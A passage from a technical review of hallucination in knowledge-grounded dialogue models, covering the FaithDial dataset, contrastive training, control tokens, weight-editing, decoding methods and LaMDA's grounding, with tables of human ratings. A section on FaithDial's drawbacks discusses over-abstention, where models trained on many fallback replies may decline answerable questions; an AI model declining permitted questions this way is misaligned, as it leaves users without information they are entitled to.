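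The audit classed 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia as disclosure, meaning the speaker's own opinions, feelings and experiences. The share was 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Many of the rest were extra facts, some of them true.

So "hallucination" here includes many statements that nobody would call errors. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) object to this in *VISTA*, for which three linguistics students sorted 888 claims from four dialogue test sets, three of them drawn at least partly from Wizard of Wikipedia. The source supported 418 claims. Of the rest, 227 were opinions or personal matters, 213 were factual claims that lacked evidence, 22 were admissions of ignorance, and only 8 contradicted the source.

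Lewis and colleagues argue that a measure of factual reliability should separate these kinds. That seems right for judging a finished system, but the strict count is easier to defend for choosing training data, because a human wizard's harmless remark can become false when a machine repeats it. The 14% figure from Gros and colleagues suggests that this happens much less often than the audit's totals might imply, though their raters saw only about 100 of the wizards' replies.

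### Models that invent more than their teachers

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the three collections and had the same two students label 200 replies from each. GPT-2, a general language model from OpenAI, hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, 19 percentage points more than the human wizards. On the other two collections, GPT-2's rate was about 15 points higher than the human rate.

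The kind of hallucination also changed. Fully hallucinated replies rose from 19.7% among the wizards to 66.0% for GPT-2, while partly hallucinated ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. The wizards typically worked the Wikipedia sentence into a chatty reply, but GPT-2 often replied with chat alone. For example, when a user asked what it thought of cinematography, GPT-2 replied that it was studying the subject and had over 15 years' experience of photography.

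The evidence for amplification is weaker for DoHA, a model that processes the source and the conversation separately. Its increases were 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia, 6 on CMU-DoG and 14 on TopicalChat. With 200 replies in each sample, chance could produce a gap of eight or nine points, so only the TopicalChat increase is convincing. A third model, which used control tokens (markers that steer the style of a reply), cut hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia to 36.0%, largely by copying.

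Dziri and colleagues suggest several causes for the amplification but test none of them:

- In training, a model always continues a human's words, but in use it continues its own. Once it has written "I'm a", it has to finish the sentence somehow.
- The usual training loss penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to anything in the examples. If the wizard wrote about a childhood holiday, the model has to make room for childhood holidays.
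- The models choose each word partly at random, which can lead them away from a well-supported reply they would otherwise have written.
- Before fine-tuning, the models had learned from internet text, and they keep some of its habits.

Personal remarks may also be easier to learn, because "I love it" fits almost any topic, while a supported reply depends on the particular passage.

### Rewriting the wizard's replies

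For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues chose to repair Wizard of Wikipedia because it had the fewest replies that editors would have to throw away entirely and its short passages are quick to check. They considered filtering out the bad replies, but there were so many that this would have left gaps in conversations or removed whole conversations. They kept conversations started by the apprentice (called the seeker in FaithDial) and dropped those in which the wizard had used no passage. This left 5,649 conversations with 50,761 turns.

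Ten crowdworkers did the editing. Each had passed a 20-question test and a trial round, and a linguistics student checked samples of their work every day. For each of the wizard's replies, an editor first labelled it as in the audit and then followed the rule for that label:

- If the reply was hallucinated, the editor replaced the unsupported part with information from the passage.
- If it was generic, the editor added something from the passage.
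- If it was faithful but uncooperative, the editor made it fit the conversation.
- If the passage didn't contain what the seeker wanted, the editor had the wizard admit this and carry on by presenting the passage in an engaging way.

Editors also had to paraphrase, and an automatic check enforced a ban on copying segments of the passage. The project defined the wizard as someone who would phrase things naturally, ask follow-up questions and ask for the seeker's opinion. The wizard was also supposed to show sympathy if the seeker mentioned a misfortune.

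One conversation opens with the seeker saying they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asking whether the wizard surfs. The passage defines surfing. The original wizard claimed to love surfing and asked whether there were many sharks nearby. In the edited version, the wizard replies, "Unfortunately, it's impossible for me to surf. Remember, I'm just your virtual bot!" It then sympathises about the sharks and explains how a surfer rides a wave towards the shore.

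The seeker's next line had asked where the wizard liked to surf. This no longer made sense after the edit, so the editor replaced it with a question about waves outside the ocean. The wizard's original reply had described a hidden cove nearby and stated that good waves are found mainly in the Pacific, where the passage has only "the ocean". In the new reply, the wizard correctly names lakes and rivers.

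In the edited surfing reply, the wizard claims to be a bot. The passage about surfing doesn't imply this, so the reply is acceptable only because of the rule about admitting ignorance. But unlike the original reply, it is true of the system that will learn from it.

The editors changed 21,447 of the wizard's replies (84.7%) and 7,172 of the seeker's lines (28.1%). They labeled only 20.9% of the original replies as faithful. Three other workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, found 94.4% faithful. The two faithfulness rates come from different people and samples, but they differ by more than 70 points, so the edits almost certainly made the replies more faithful.

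The 94.4% figure may be too high. Lewis and colleagues' students checked 227 turns from FaithDial and three similar test sets claim by claim. They disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of the turns, usually because the original annotators had been too lenient. Of about 82 turns those annotators had passed, the students found unsupported or contradicted factual claims in 34 and opinions or expressions of uncertainty in another 18. FaithDial's own error rate remains unknown because Lewis and colleagues deliberately added some conversations with contradictions to their sample and don't report a separate figure for FaithDial.

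The ban on copying made density much lower than in the original replies, while word coverage hardly changed. The editors shortened, reordered and reworded the source passages, and sometimes drew an inference. One editor turned a passage that defines homebrewing as brewing beer on a small scale for personal use into a question to the seeker: "So you just brew enough for yourself?"

### Training with deliberately wrong replies

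Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the edited conversations. The version of T5 that did best in their tests also used a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which trains a model to tell a good example from bad ones. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Dziri and colleagues add it to the usual word-by-word loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

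Here $s_0$ is a score for how well the faithful reply matches its context (the passage and the conversation so far), and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the scores of up to eight hallucinated replies. Each score is the dot product of a context vector and a reply vector. The loss is small when the faithful reply scores much higher than the hallucinated ones.

Suppose the faithful reply scores 2 and two hallucinated replies score 1 and 0. The fraction is then $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1) = 0.67$ and the loss is 0.41. If training lowers the hallucinated replies' scores to 0 and −1, the loss falls to 0.17.

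Some of the hallucinated replies were written by the original wizards and labelled as hallucinated by the editors. To make the others, a program changes the meaning of the passage by replacing a verb or an entity, such as a name, and a model trained on the old conversations writes a reply based on the altered passage. If the program changed the price on the hotel's page from 15 to 40 euros, for example, the model might write "it's 40 euros extra". Because such a reply reads as well as the correct one, a model learning to tell the two apart has to check them against the original passage.

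The method needs a faithful reply to contrast with the bad ones, so Dziri and colleagues couldn't apply it to the original Wizard of Wikipedia.

### What human raters found

The quality scores below, from 1 to 4, measure cooperativeness, abstractiveness (whether the reply reuses the passage in a new way) and engagingness (whether it invites the user to continue). All the models here are versions of T5.

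| Training | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Original, worst-fitting examples dropped | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Original, then FaithDial | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.44 | 2.37 |
| FaithDial with InfoNCE | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Training on the edited dialogues cut hallucination by more than half and raised all three quality scores, using about a third as much data as the original collection. Training on the original conversations first made little further difference.

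Adding InfoNCE to plain FaithDial training reduced hallucination by only about seven replies in 200, less than its place at the top of the table suggests. It improved abstractiveness more clearly, from 2.43 to 2.92, perhaps because the wrong replies forced the model to attend to what the passage means.

Even so, the model trained on the edited dialogues hallucinated in about one reply in five, compared with about one in eighteen of the edited training replies. Clean examples evidently can't remove every hallucination that comes from the model itself. But models don't always amplify the hallucinations in their training data, since the T5 trained on the original dialogues hallucinated less often than the human wizards it had learned from.

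The difference was larger still on questions that the passage can't answer. Three annotators judged the replies to 200 of these and found that T5 trained on FaithDial with InfoNCE handled 83.2% appropriately, compared with 33.3% for T5 trained on the original dialogues with the worst-fitting examples removed. When a user asked each model whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, the one trained on the original dialogues claimed to be a nurse. The one trained on FaithDial answered that it couldn't be a paramedic because it was a bot, and explained what paramedics do. Since the two models differ in both data and training method, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the editing from that of InfoNCE.

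### Whether the gain was free

Taken at face value, these results show no trade-off. On conversations like those in FaithDial, training made T5 both more faithful and better to talk to, which would mean that it pushed the frontier outward. Dziri and colleagues also tested the model on conversations from other collections, where the results were more mixed. In each pair of rows below, the first model was trained on the same collection it was tested on, and the second was trained on FaithDial.

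| Tested on | Trained on | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| | FaithDial | 41.0% | 3.07 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 3.43 | 2.51 | 1.57 |
| | FaithDial | 48.4% | 3.29 | 3.23 | 2.14 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| | FaithDial | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.67 | 2.78 |

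On Wizard of Wikipedia, everything improves again. On TopicalChat, the FaithDial model hallucinates far less but scores lower on both cooperativeness and engagingness. On CMU-DoG it loses a little cooperativeness and gains engagingness. (The discussion in the FaithDial paper has engagingness falling there too, but its own table shows this rise.)

One of the published examples shows what the TopicalChat raters may have disliked. A user mentions that the University of Iowa's locker room for visiting football teams is pink and wonders why, which the source doesn't explain. The model trained on TopicalChat replies with a guess that the visitors are scared of the colour. The FaithDial model replies that it doesn't know, calls a pink room interesting, and changes the subject to the highest score in the history of football. This reply follows the editors' rule for unanswerable questions. It works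 tolerably for someone who wants information about football, but someone who is just chatting might prefer the guess.

TopicalChat has no fixed roles and much longer sources, so it is unfamiliar to a model trained on single-sentence sources. The drop may therefore come as much from this mismatch as from faithfulness. A hotel guest is more like FaithDial's seeker than like TopicalChat's speakers, so the drop might be smaller at a hotel's front desk.

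Raters scored quality only for faithful replies, a more serious problem that also affects the favourable results. The original T5's quality averages include at most 84 of its 200 replies, compared with about 150 for the FaithDial version. On TopicalChat, the numbers were at most 57 and 118.

The excluded replies weren't a random selection. Among the human wizards' faithful replies, 98.9% were plain statements of fact, because a personal story or an unsupported opinion made a reply count as hallucinated. A model that learned from these wizards probably put much of its engaging material into the replies that the raters never scored. Its engagingness score of 1.72 covers only the remaining replies. Nobody asked whether users would have found the old model's replies duller overall if the hallucinated ones were included.

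An older experiment gives some reason to doubt it. Dinan and colleagues had people chat with two kinds of model and rate how much they liked the whole conversation, from 1 to 5. One kind picked its replies from those that human wizards had written, so it repeated their personal claims as its own, such as owning a Kindle. It also made bad mistakes, such as recommending Crete to someone who wanted to visit Ireland. The other kind wrote its own replies, copied large chunks of Wikipedia and was usually accurate. On topics from the training data, people rated the less accurate first kind higher, at 3.43 against 2.92. The second kind also gave formulaic replies and often stated facts without inviting an answer, so invention may not explain the whole difference.

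As well as removing inventions, the editors rewrote what remained in a livelier style. In FaithDial, the wizard often combines a fact with a follow-up question (35.5%) or with an opinion that the passage supports (36.2%). The editors changed 84.7% of the replies, although only 79.1% had been unfaithful or uncooperative, so at least one reply in twenty was already acceptable before they changed it. A model trained on these livelier replies would probably become more engaging even if the editors had left every invention in place.

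Separating the two effects would require training one model on replies from which editors had only deleted the unsupported parts, and another on replies they had only made livelier. The closest published result comes from the T5 trained on the original dialogues after an automatic method had removed the worst-fitting examples and left the style of the others unchanged. This lowered hallucination by 13 points, about two fifths of what FaithDial achieved, and the quality scores barely changed. The model's replies also shared more words with the passage, with token F1 rising from 61.7 to 65.0, so copying may account for some of the reduction in hallucination. On this evidence, cleaner examples alone barely affect style, and the improvement in FaithDial came from the editors' writing.

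Dziri and colleagues did not measure two other possible drawbacks. The first is over-abstention. In a sample of 45 edited conversations, 48% contained something that couldn't be answered from the passage, and on average the editors had turned a third of the wizard's replies in a conversation into fallback replies. Personal questions prompted 30% of these and requests for opinions 20%, but the other half responded to factual questions about the topic. The original wizards had about 61 sentences to choose from, while the editors had only the passage the wizard had clicked on, so Wikipedia may well have contained some of the missing answers. A model trained on this many fallback replies could learn to decline too readily. Dziri and colleagues tested such a model on 200 questions it should have declined, but not on a matching set it should have answered.

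The second is informativeness, which none of the three quality scores measures. The edited replies average about 20 words and punctuation marks, compared with 27 for the passages, and some of the shortening removed content. According to one passage, a wider audience began to use the internet in 1995, when restrictions on commercial traffic ended. In the edited reply, more people used it after "some restrictions on internet use" ended that year. This is faithful and nicely reworded, but it doesn't tell the seeker what the restrictions were.

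## 2021–2025: copying from the source and attempts to avoid it

Rewriting training dialogues by hand is slow and expensive. A year before FaithDial, researchers at Google tried to get faithful replies from a model trained on the original conversations. They automatically labelled each training reply for faithfulness, then directed the trained model to write only faithful replies. The model became more faithful but also copied more from the source, and several groups have since tried to reduce the copying while keeping the gain in faithfulness.

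### Control tokens

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, worked with Wizard of Wikipedia. About 44% of the wizards' training replies used the first person, and an inference model judged that only 23% followed from the passage. Discarding the rest would have cost most of the data, so they kept everything and put three control tokens (special markers) in front of the model's input:

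- The *objective voice* token records whether the reply contains a first-person singular pronoun such as "I" or "my".
- The *word overlap* token records whether the reply's word coverage is in the lowest, middle or highest third of the training replies.
- The *entailment* token records whether the inference model judges that the reply follows from the passage.

During training, a program sets these tokens, $c$, from the true reply, and the model learns to predict that reply given $c$ by minimising $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid r_{<t}, \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{H}, u, c)$. When the model is in use, there is no true reply to measure, so the tokens stay fixed at "no first person", "high overlap" and "entailed".

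Of the hotel replies, this combination favours the copied one and the thin one, which would both earn all three desired labels. The full reply would fail on objective voice because it contains "I'm afraid", and its word coverage of 44% would probably put it in the middle third for overlap.

Three raters scored 100 replies per model from 1 to 5. Adding the tokens to T5 raised faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and lowered relevance (how well the reply suits the conversation) from 4.84 to 4.66. Fluency stayed at 5.00, but the raters judged only whether the language was understandable and proficient, so a sentence copied from Wikipedia would easily score well.

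The drawback is clearer in the published examples. When a user asked when a chemist had made a Chanel perfume, plain T5 answered that he was making it in the 1920s. T5 with the tokens repeated the whole source sentence, which describes a scent for the "liberated spirit" of that decade. Copying doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Asked whether George Foreman invented the grill that bears his name, GPT-2 with the tokens replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". This answer is wrong, even though all its content words appear in the source.

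Rashkin and colleagues also tried sampling up to ten replies, stopping when one passed all three checks. Combined with the tokens, this method scored 4.42 for faithfulness and 4.82 for relevance, keeping most of the faithfulness gain with almost no loss of relevance. It seems to improve the trade-off between the two, but the raters didn't score copying.

FaithDial's raters found a much larger cost. Among versions of T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, the tokens cut hallucination from 55.8% to 44.2%, but cooperativeness fell from 2.97 to 1.97 and abstractiveness from 1.95 to 0.92. An average of 0.92 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, so either the scores or the description of the scale must be wrong. Both scores probably did fall, since the tokens also lowered them by about a point in models trained on the edited dialogues. In those models, the tokens reduced hallucination only slightly,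 from 23.2% to 20.8%.

Dropping the worst-fitting training examples reduced hallucination slightly more than the tokens did, with little change in the quality scores. The two methods produced about the same word overlap with the source (token F1 of 65.0 and 65.2). The raters must therefore have disliked something that token F1 doesn't measure, perhaps long copied passages.

Two later studies also used human ratings to evaluate control tokens on Wizard of Wikipedia. Each of the two effects went in the same direction across all four evaluations, but its size varied.

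| Ratings | Faithfulness, without and with tokens | Fit with the conversation, without and with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | 3.66 → 4.64 (out of 5) | 4.84 → 4.66 (out of 5) |
| FaithDial's raters | 55.8% → 44.2% hallucinated | 2.97 → 1.97 (out of 4) |
| Daheim and colleagues | 72.3% → 85.5% supported | 1.74 → 1.58 (out of 3) |
| Chawla and colleagues | 88.0% → 90.7% supported | 0.76 → 0.72 (out of 1) |

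### Comparing systems at equal levels of copying

To see how much of a summarisation system's gain in faithfulness comes from copying, Ladhak and colleagues trained four control models on examples with different levels of copying and plotted the models' faithfulness against how much they copied. They call a system's distance above or below the resulting curve, at its own level of copying, its *effective faithfulness*.

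For the news headlines, straight lines between the four control models give these comparisons:

| System | Word coverage | Faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Worst-fitting examples dropped | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Trained only on words judged supported | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

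Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the two existing methods, in the second and third rows, owe most of their improvement to copying. Their figures don't quite support this. The ordinary model is itself well below the curve, and the curve rises by only about 0.6 points between its level of copying and that of the model in the second row, which gained 3.8 points. Most of that gain came from catching up with the curve. What the test does show is that neither method beat the simple alternative of training on examples with a suitable level of copying. (On a second dataset, of how-to articles, the method in the third row did beat it.)

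The selector was their own attempt to get above the curve. All four control models write a summary, a checker trained on human judgements marks which ones are faithful, and the selector picks the faithful one that copies least from the source. Its headlines were about as faithful as the ordinary model's, with word coverage 11 points lower. This put the selector 2.5 points above the curve, which could be chance because people rated only 200 headlines per system, but it was also above the curve on the how-to articles. With human judgements in place of the checker, the same procedure would have reached 98% faithfulness at a word coverage of 64%, because the four summaries nearly always included a faithful one in fresh words. The difficulty was identifying it.

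The test needs training examples that vary in how much they copy, which Wizard of Wikipedia has. Nobody in the studies here drew such a curve for dialogue, but Rashkin and colleagues tried T5 with each control token separately, which allows a rough version of the comparison:

| Tokens used | Word coverage | Replies judged to follow from the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| Objective voice | 70.7% | 65.1% |
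| Word overlap | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Entailment | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| All three | 84.2% | 89.4% |

The word overlap token encourages copying most directly, but the objective voice token produced more supported replies with less copying, by discouraging first-person statements. The entailment token led to almost the same word coverage as the overlap token, but the share of its replies that passed the inference check was 19 points higher. Some of the gain from control tokens therefore seems to be real rather than a result of copying. However, the same inference model was used to set the entailment tokens in training and to check the replies, and this kind of checker tends to favour copied text.

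The entailment token also raised word coverage by 14 points, although it does not refer to copying. This is probably because the wizards' faithful replies were mostly the ones that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording, so a model that learned to imitate them also learned to copy.

### Subtracting hallucination from the weights

Daheim and colleagues tried to separate the two habits by editing the model's weights after training. They built on task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023. The first step is to fine-tune a model on the dialogues, which gives the weights $\theta_0$. Further training on hallucinated replies produces an "anti-expert" with the weights $\theta_{AE}$. The difference $\tau_1 = \theta_{AE} - \theta_0$, called a task vector, records how the weights move as a model learns to hallucinate. Moving them the opposite way should make it hallucinate less:

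$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda \tau_1,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the step.

This treats every weight alike, although some probably have more to do with hallucination than others. *Elastic Weight Removal* (EWR) therefore scales each change by the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how much the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. For each weight, the calculation averages a squared gradient over a set of examples $\mathcal{D}$:

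$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(r \mid \mathcal{K}, \mathcal{H}, u)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2.$$

To offset the copying that comes with discouraging hallucination, Daheim and colleagues also trained an expert in rephrasing, with task vector $\tau_2$. The full formula, applied to each weight separately, is

$$\theta' = \frac{\lambda_0 f_0 \theta_0 - \lambda_1 f_1 \tau_1 + \lambda_2 f_2 \tau_2}{\lambda_0 f_0 + \lambda_1 f_1 + \lambda_2 f_2}.$$

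Here $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the Fisher values for the original dialogues, the hallucinated replies and the rephrased replies, and the three $\lambda$s set the overall influence of each part.

Suppose a model has two weights, both 0.50, and training the anti-expert moves both to 0.60, so $\tau_1 = 0.10$ for each. The rephrasing expert is switched off ($\lambda_2 = 0$), and the other $\lambda$s are 1.

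| Weight | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | Task arithmetic | EWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | (49.5 − 0.1)/100 = 0.494 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | (2.0 − 0.1)/5 = 0.38 |

Weight A matters a great deal for ordinary dialogue, so EWR leaves it almost unchanged. Weight B matters less, and EWR lowers it by 0.12. Only 0.02 of that fall comes from subtracting the anti-expert's change, and the other 0.10 comes from the division, which pulls the original weight towards zero. The published formula therefore weakens the weights associated with hallucination as well as reversing what the anti-expert learned.

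For Wizard of Wikipedia, the hallucinated examples were the wizard replies that FaithDial's editors had labelled as such. Other datasets lack these labels, so Daheim and colleagues paired each reply with a source from a different conversation, which makes almost any reply unsupported. This worked about as well as the real labels. The rephrasing expert was trained on replies with low density but high word coverage, which use the source's words without copying long stretches of it.

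They applied these methods to Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, with 250 million or 780 million weights. On Wizard of Wikipedia, EWR without the rephrasing expert lowered the share of the smaller model's replies flagged by FaithCritic from 24.3% to 18.1%, but raised density from 12.4 to 13.5. Adding it to control tokens lowered the share from 10.3% to 5.7% and raised density from 13.9 to 16.3.

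With the anti-expert's influence fixed and the rephrasing expert's varied, the smaller model beat the original on both FaithCritic and density across a range of settings. By these measures, the trade-off between faithfulness and copying had improved. However, the FaithCritic scores are questionable evidence here because FaithCritic was trained on the same labelled wizard replies as the anti-expert. Subtracting the anti-expert therefore removes the kind of reply that FaithCritic recognises best.

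The human ratings are more reliable. Three graduate students judged 218 examples for each model. They scored cooperativeness from 1 to 3, giving a 3 to replies that acknowledged what the user said and asked a follow-up question. They also marked whether each reply rephrased its source or largely copied it. DSTC9, the second dataset, consists of customer-service conversations with answers from FAQ lists, so it resembles the hotel example.

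| Model | Wizard: supported | Cooperative | Rephrased | DSTC9: supported | Cooperative | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 19% | 89.7% | 2.83 | 71% |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 12% | 94.7% | 2.72 | 42% |
| Tokens and task arithmetic | 88.8% | 1.58 | 16% | 97.0% | 2.63 | 40% |
| Tokens and EWR | 96.8% | 1.50 | 8% | 98.0% | 2.50 | 36% |
| EWR with rephrasing expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 25% | 94.7% | 2.41 | 49% |

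Combining control tokens with EWR produced the most faithful replies on both datasets, but also the fewest rephrased ones. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the original model already copied about four in five replies, so the share of rephrased replies had little room to fall. On DSTC9, that share fell by half, while faithfulness rose by eight points.

EWR with the rephrasing expert was meant to improve both faithfulness and rephrasing. Both improved on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the gain in faithfulness was under three points and not statistically significant, and cooperativeness fell. On DSTC9, faithfulness rose by five points and rephrasing fell by 22. Daheim and colleagues suspect that the way they chose examples for the expert caused this fall. The staff replies in DSTC9 end with follow-up questions, which have low density because they are unrelated to the source, so the expert may have learned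 from replies that weren't rephrasing anything.

Some of the simpler methods in the same experiments may deserve more attention. CaPE, which Choubey and colleagues introduced for summarization in 2021, subtracts the anti-expert and adds an expert in faithful replies, without using Fisher information. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it cut the smaller model's flagged replies from 24.3% to 13.2%, raised Q² from 76.2 to 78.2 and lowered density from 12.4 to 11.2. All three measures also improved for the larger model. But on DSTC9, CaPE made the smaller model copy more and lowered its BLEU score, and there was no human evaluation of CaPE's replies.

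EWR made little measurable difference once the training dialogues were clean. For a model trained and tested on FaithDial, FaithCritic flagged 0.3% of replies before EWR and 0.1% after, and Q² stayed at 66.4. The model may still have hallucinated, since people found many errors that FaithCritic had missed in other models' replies, but these measures could no longer register an improvement.

### Planning the reply first

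A faithful reply can fit badly into a conversation because it copies the source, but a reworded reply can also ignore what the user said. Chawla and colleagues showed that faithfulness to the source and responsiveness to the user compete directly in a T5 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. When they deleted words from the conversation in the model's input, its replies scored higher on attribution and lower on specificity. Deleting words from the source had the opposite effect. This method can shift the trade-off in either direction without further training.

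PLEDGE was meant to let the model serve both goals by planning each reply before writing it. The plan is either an ordered list of keywords or a set of labels for properties such as objectivity, emotion and closeness to the source. An editing model then replaces parts of the plan typical of low-scoring replies with parts typical of high-scoring ones. It learned the difference from the plans behind the 30% of training replies with the best combined automatic scores and the 30% with the worst.

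Editing keyword plans had not improved human ratings. With label plans, nine rounds of editing raised human-rated attribution from 0.83 to 0.87 but lowered specificity from 0.75 to 0.72, the familiar trade-off. One published example suggests how the editor worked. It changed a reply that began "i'm not sure, but i do know that iguanas can range in length" to "yes they can range in length including their tail", which is shorter and blander and fits the automatic measure of specificity.

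People rated the keyword-planning model at 0.77 for specificity and 0.87 for attribution. They rated plain T5, which used no plan, at 0.76 and 0.88. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors, so planning had no measurable effect. Chawla and colleagues leave open whether planning can help.

### Mixing two predictions without fine-tuning

A model's wording also depends on decoding, the procedure that picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. Always picking the most likely word tends to produce copying. Picking partly at random gives more variety, but *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that it also makes replies less faithful. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) presents CoDe, a method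 that aims for natural wording without the randomness and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

For each word, CoDe runs the model twice, once with the source and once with only the conversation. If $z_{\mathcal{K}}$ and $z_0$ are the two sets of raw scores for the possible next words, the mixed probabilities are

$$p = \text{softmax}\big[\alpha z_{\mathcal{K}} + (1-\alpha) z_0\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ changes from word to word, rising when the two predictions disagree or when the prediction with the source is more confident. With the recommended setting, $\alpha$ is 0.75 if the two predictions are identical and rises as they diverge, provided they remain equally confident. In the hotel's reply, both runs might well produce "I'm afraid", but only the run with the source would have the information that Sunday breakfast starts at 8. A second step gives a bonus to candidate words that are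 close in meaning to words in the source or that draw heavily on it.

Yang and colleagues tested CoDe on six models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. For Llama 2 7B on FaithDial's conversations, a judge model rated 90.8% of replies faithful with CoDe and 86.9% when the model always chose the most likely word. A score for using the source without copying long stretches (word coverage divided by the square root of density) was almost unchanged, at 29.9 and 30.0. Context-aware decoding, an earlier method that amplifies the source's influence, was almost as faithful as CoDe (90.4%) but scored only 21.7 on this measure.

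CoDe still trades faithfulness against avoiding copying. Without the bonus for words related to the source, its score for avoiding copying rose to 33.9, but only 85.5% of its replies were faithful. So the mixing reduces copying at some loss of faithfulness, and the bonus does the reverse. The balance was good for Llama 2, but for Mistral 7B, faithfulness rose from 89.8% to 91.3% while the score for avoiding copying fell from 41.3 to 38.7.

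Five people also compared replies from Llama 2 on 200 of FaithDial's examples. For creativity, they preferred CoDe's replies 1.25 times as often as those made of the likeliest words (a majority of only 56%, leaving out ties) and 5.5 times as often as those from context-aware decoding. For naturalness, they preferred CoDe's replies 1.5 times as often as the likeliest-word replies (60%, leaving out ties). They also found CoDe's replies more faithful than those of every method they compared it with. For this one model, then, people saw gains in both faithfulness and writing quality, which neither EWR nor content planning had clearly achieved.

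The gains are modest, and running the model twice for every word adds computation to each reply, whereas EWR adds none once the weights are merged. Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other decoding methods but not with a model fine-tuned for faithfulness, so their results don't show whether it can replace fine-tuning or works best on top of it.

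## 2022–2023: training on human judgements of support and usefulness

The dialogue models in those experiments had at most 14 billion weights, and the fine-tuned ones learned mainly from replies that people had written. In 2022, Google and its sister company DeepMind published two much larger systems that also learned from people's judgements of the systems' own replies. Raters judged both whether a reply was good and whether evidence supported it, so training could in principle improve both. By 2023, several companies were offering similar systems to the public, and researchers began to check whether the replies people liked were also well supported.

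### LaMDA

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's family of dialogue models with 2 to 137 billion weights. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with a LaMDA model to collect training data, and five other workers judged whether each of its replies was sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting.

The labels became training text. Given a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality, the model learned to predict the rating. The same model could then write several replies, discard any it rated as unsafe, and show the user the one with the highest value of

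$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

Thoppilan and colleagues also used these ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in existing dialogue, and trained the model to write similar replies.

For support, workers steered another 4,000 conversations towards questions of fact. They picked out the replies that made claims about the world and skipped claims that three workers already knew to be true. For the rest, they wrote search queries and edited the reply to match what they found, adding web addresses. From records like these, the model learned to work in steps:

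1. It drafts a reply.
2. It reads the draft and sends a query to a search system, a calculator and a translator.
3. It reads the result and writes either another query or the final reply.

When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career began about fifty years before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches combining their names found no such link. The final reply instead included the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement, with a citation to a gallery's website.

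Thoppilan and colleagues count a reply as grounded if raters can confirm its claims in a known source. This measure is closer to factuality than to faithfulness. If $n$ is the number of replies, $c$ the number that make a claim about the world, and $s$ the number whose claims have support, then groundedness is $s/c$ and their version of informativeness is $s/n$. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives $c/n$, the share of replies that make any claim about the world. The last column below shows this share, and all figures are percentages.

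| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Grounded | Informative | Makes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 | 65 |
| 2B, all fine-tuning | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 53.0 | 41.8 | 79 |
| 8B, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 47.1 | 29.5 | 63 |
| 8B, all fine-tuning | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 64.6 | 50.2 | 78 |
| 137B, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 57.9 | 41.3 | 71 |
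| 137B, quality and safety only | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 67.9 | 50.5 | 74 |
| 137B, all fine-tuning | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 73.2 | 62.3 | 85 |

At every size, fine-tuned LaMDA made claims in more of its replies than the model without fine-tuning, and a larger share of those replies had support, so its better grounding did not come from saying less. Fine-tuning also improved grounding more than scale did, since the fine-tuned 8B model was better grounded than the 137B model without fine-tuning.

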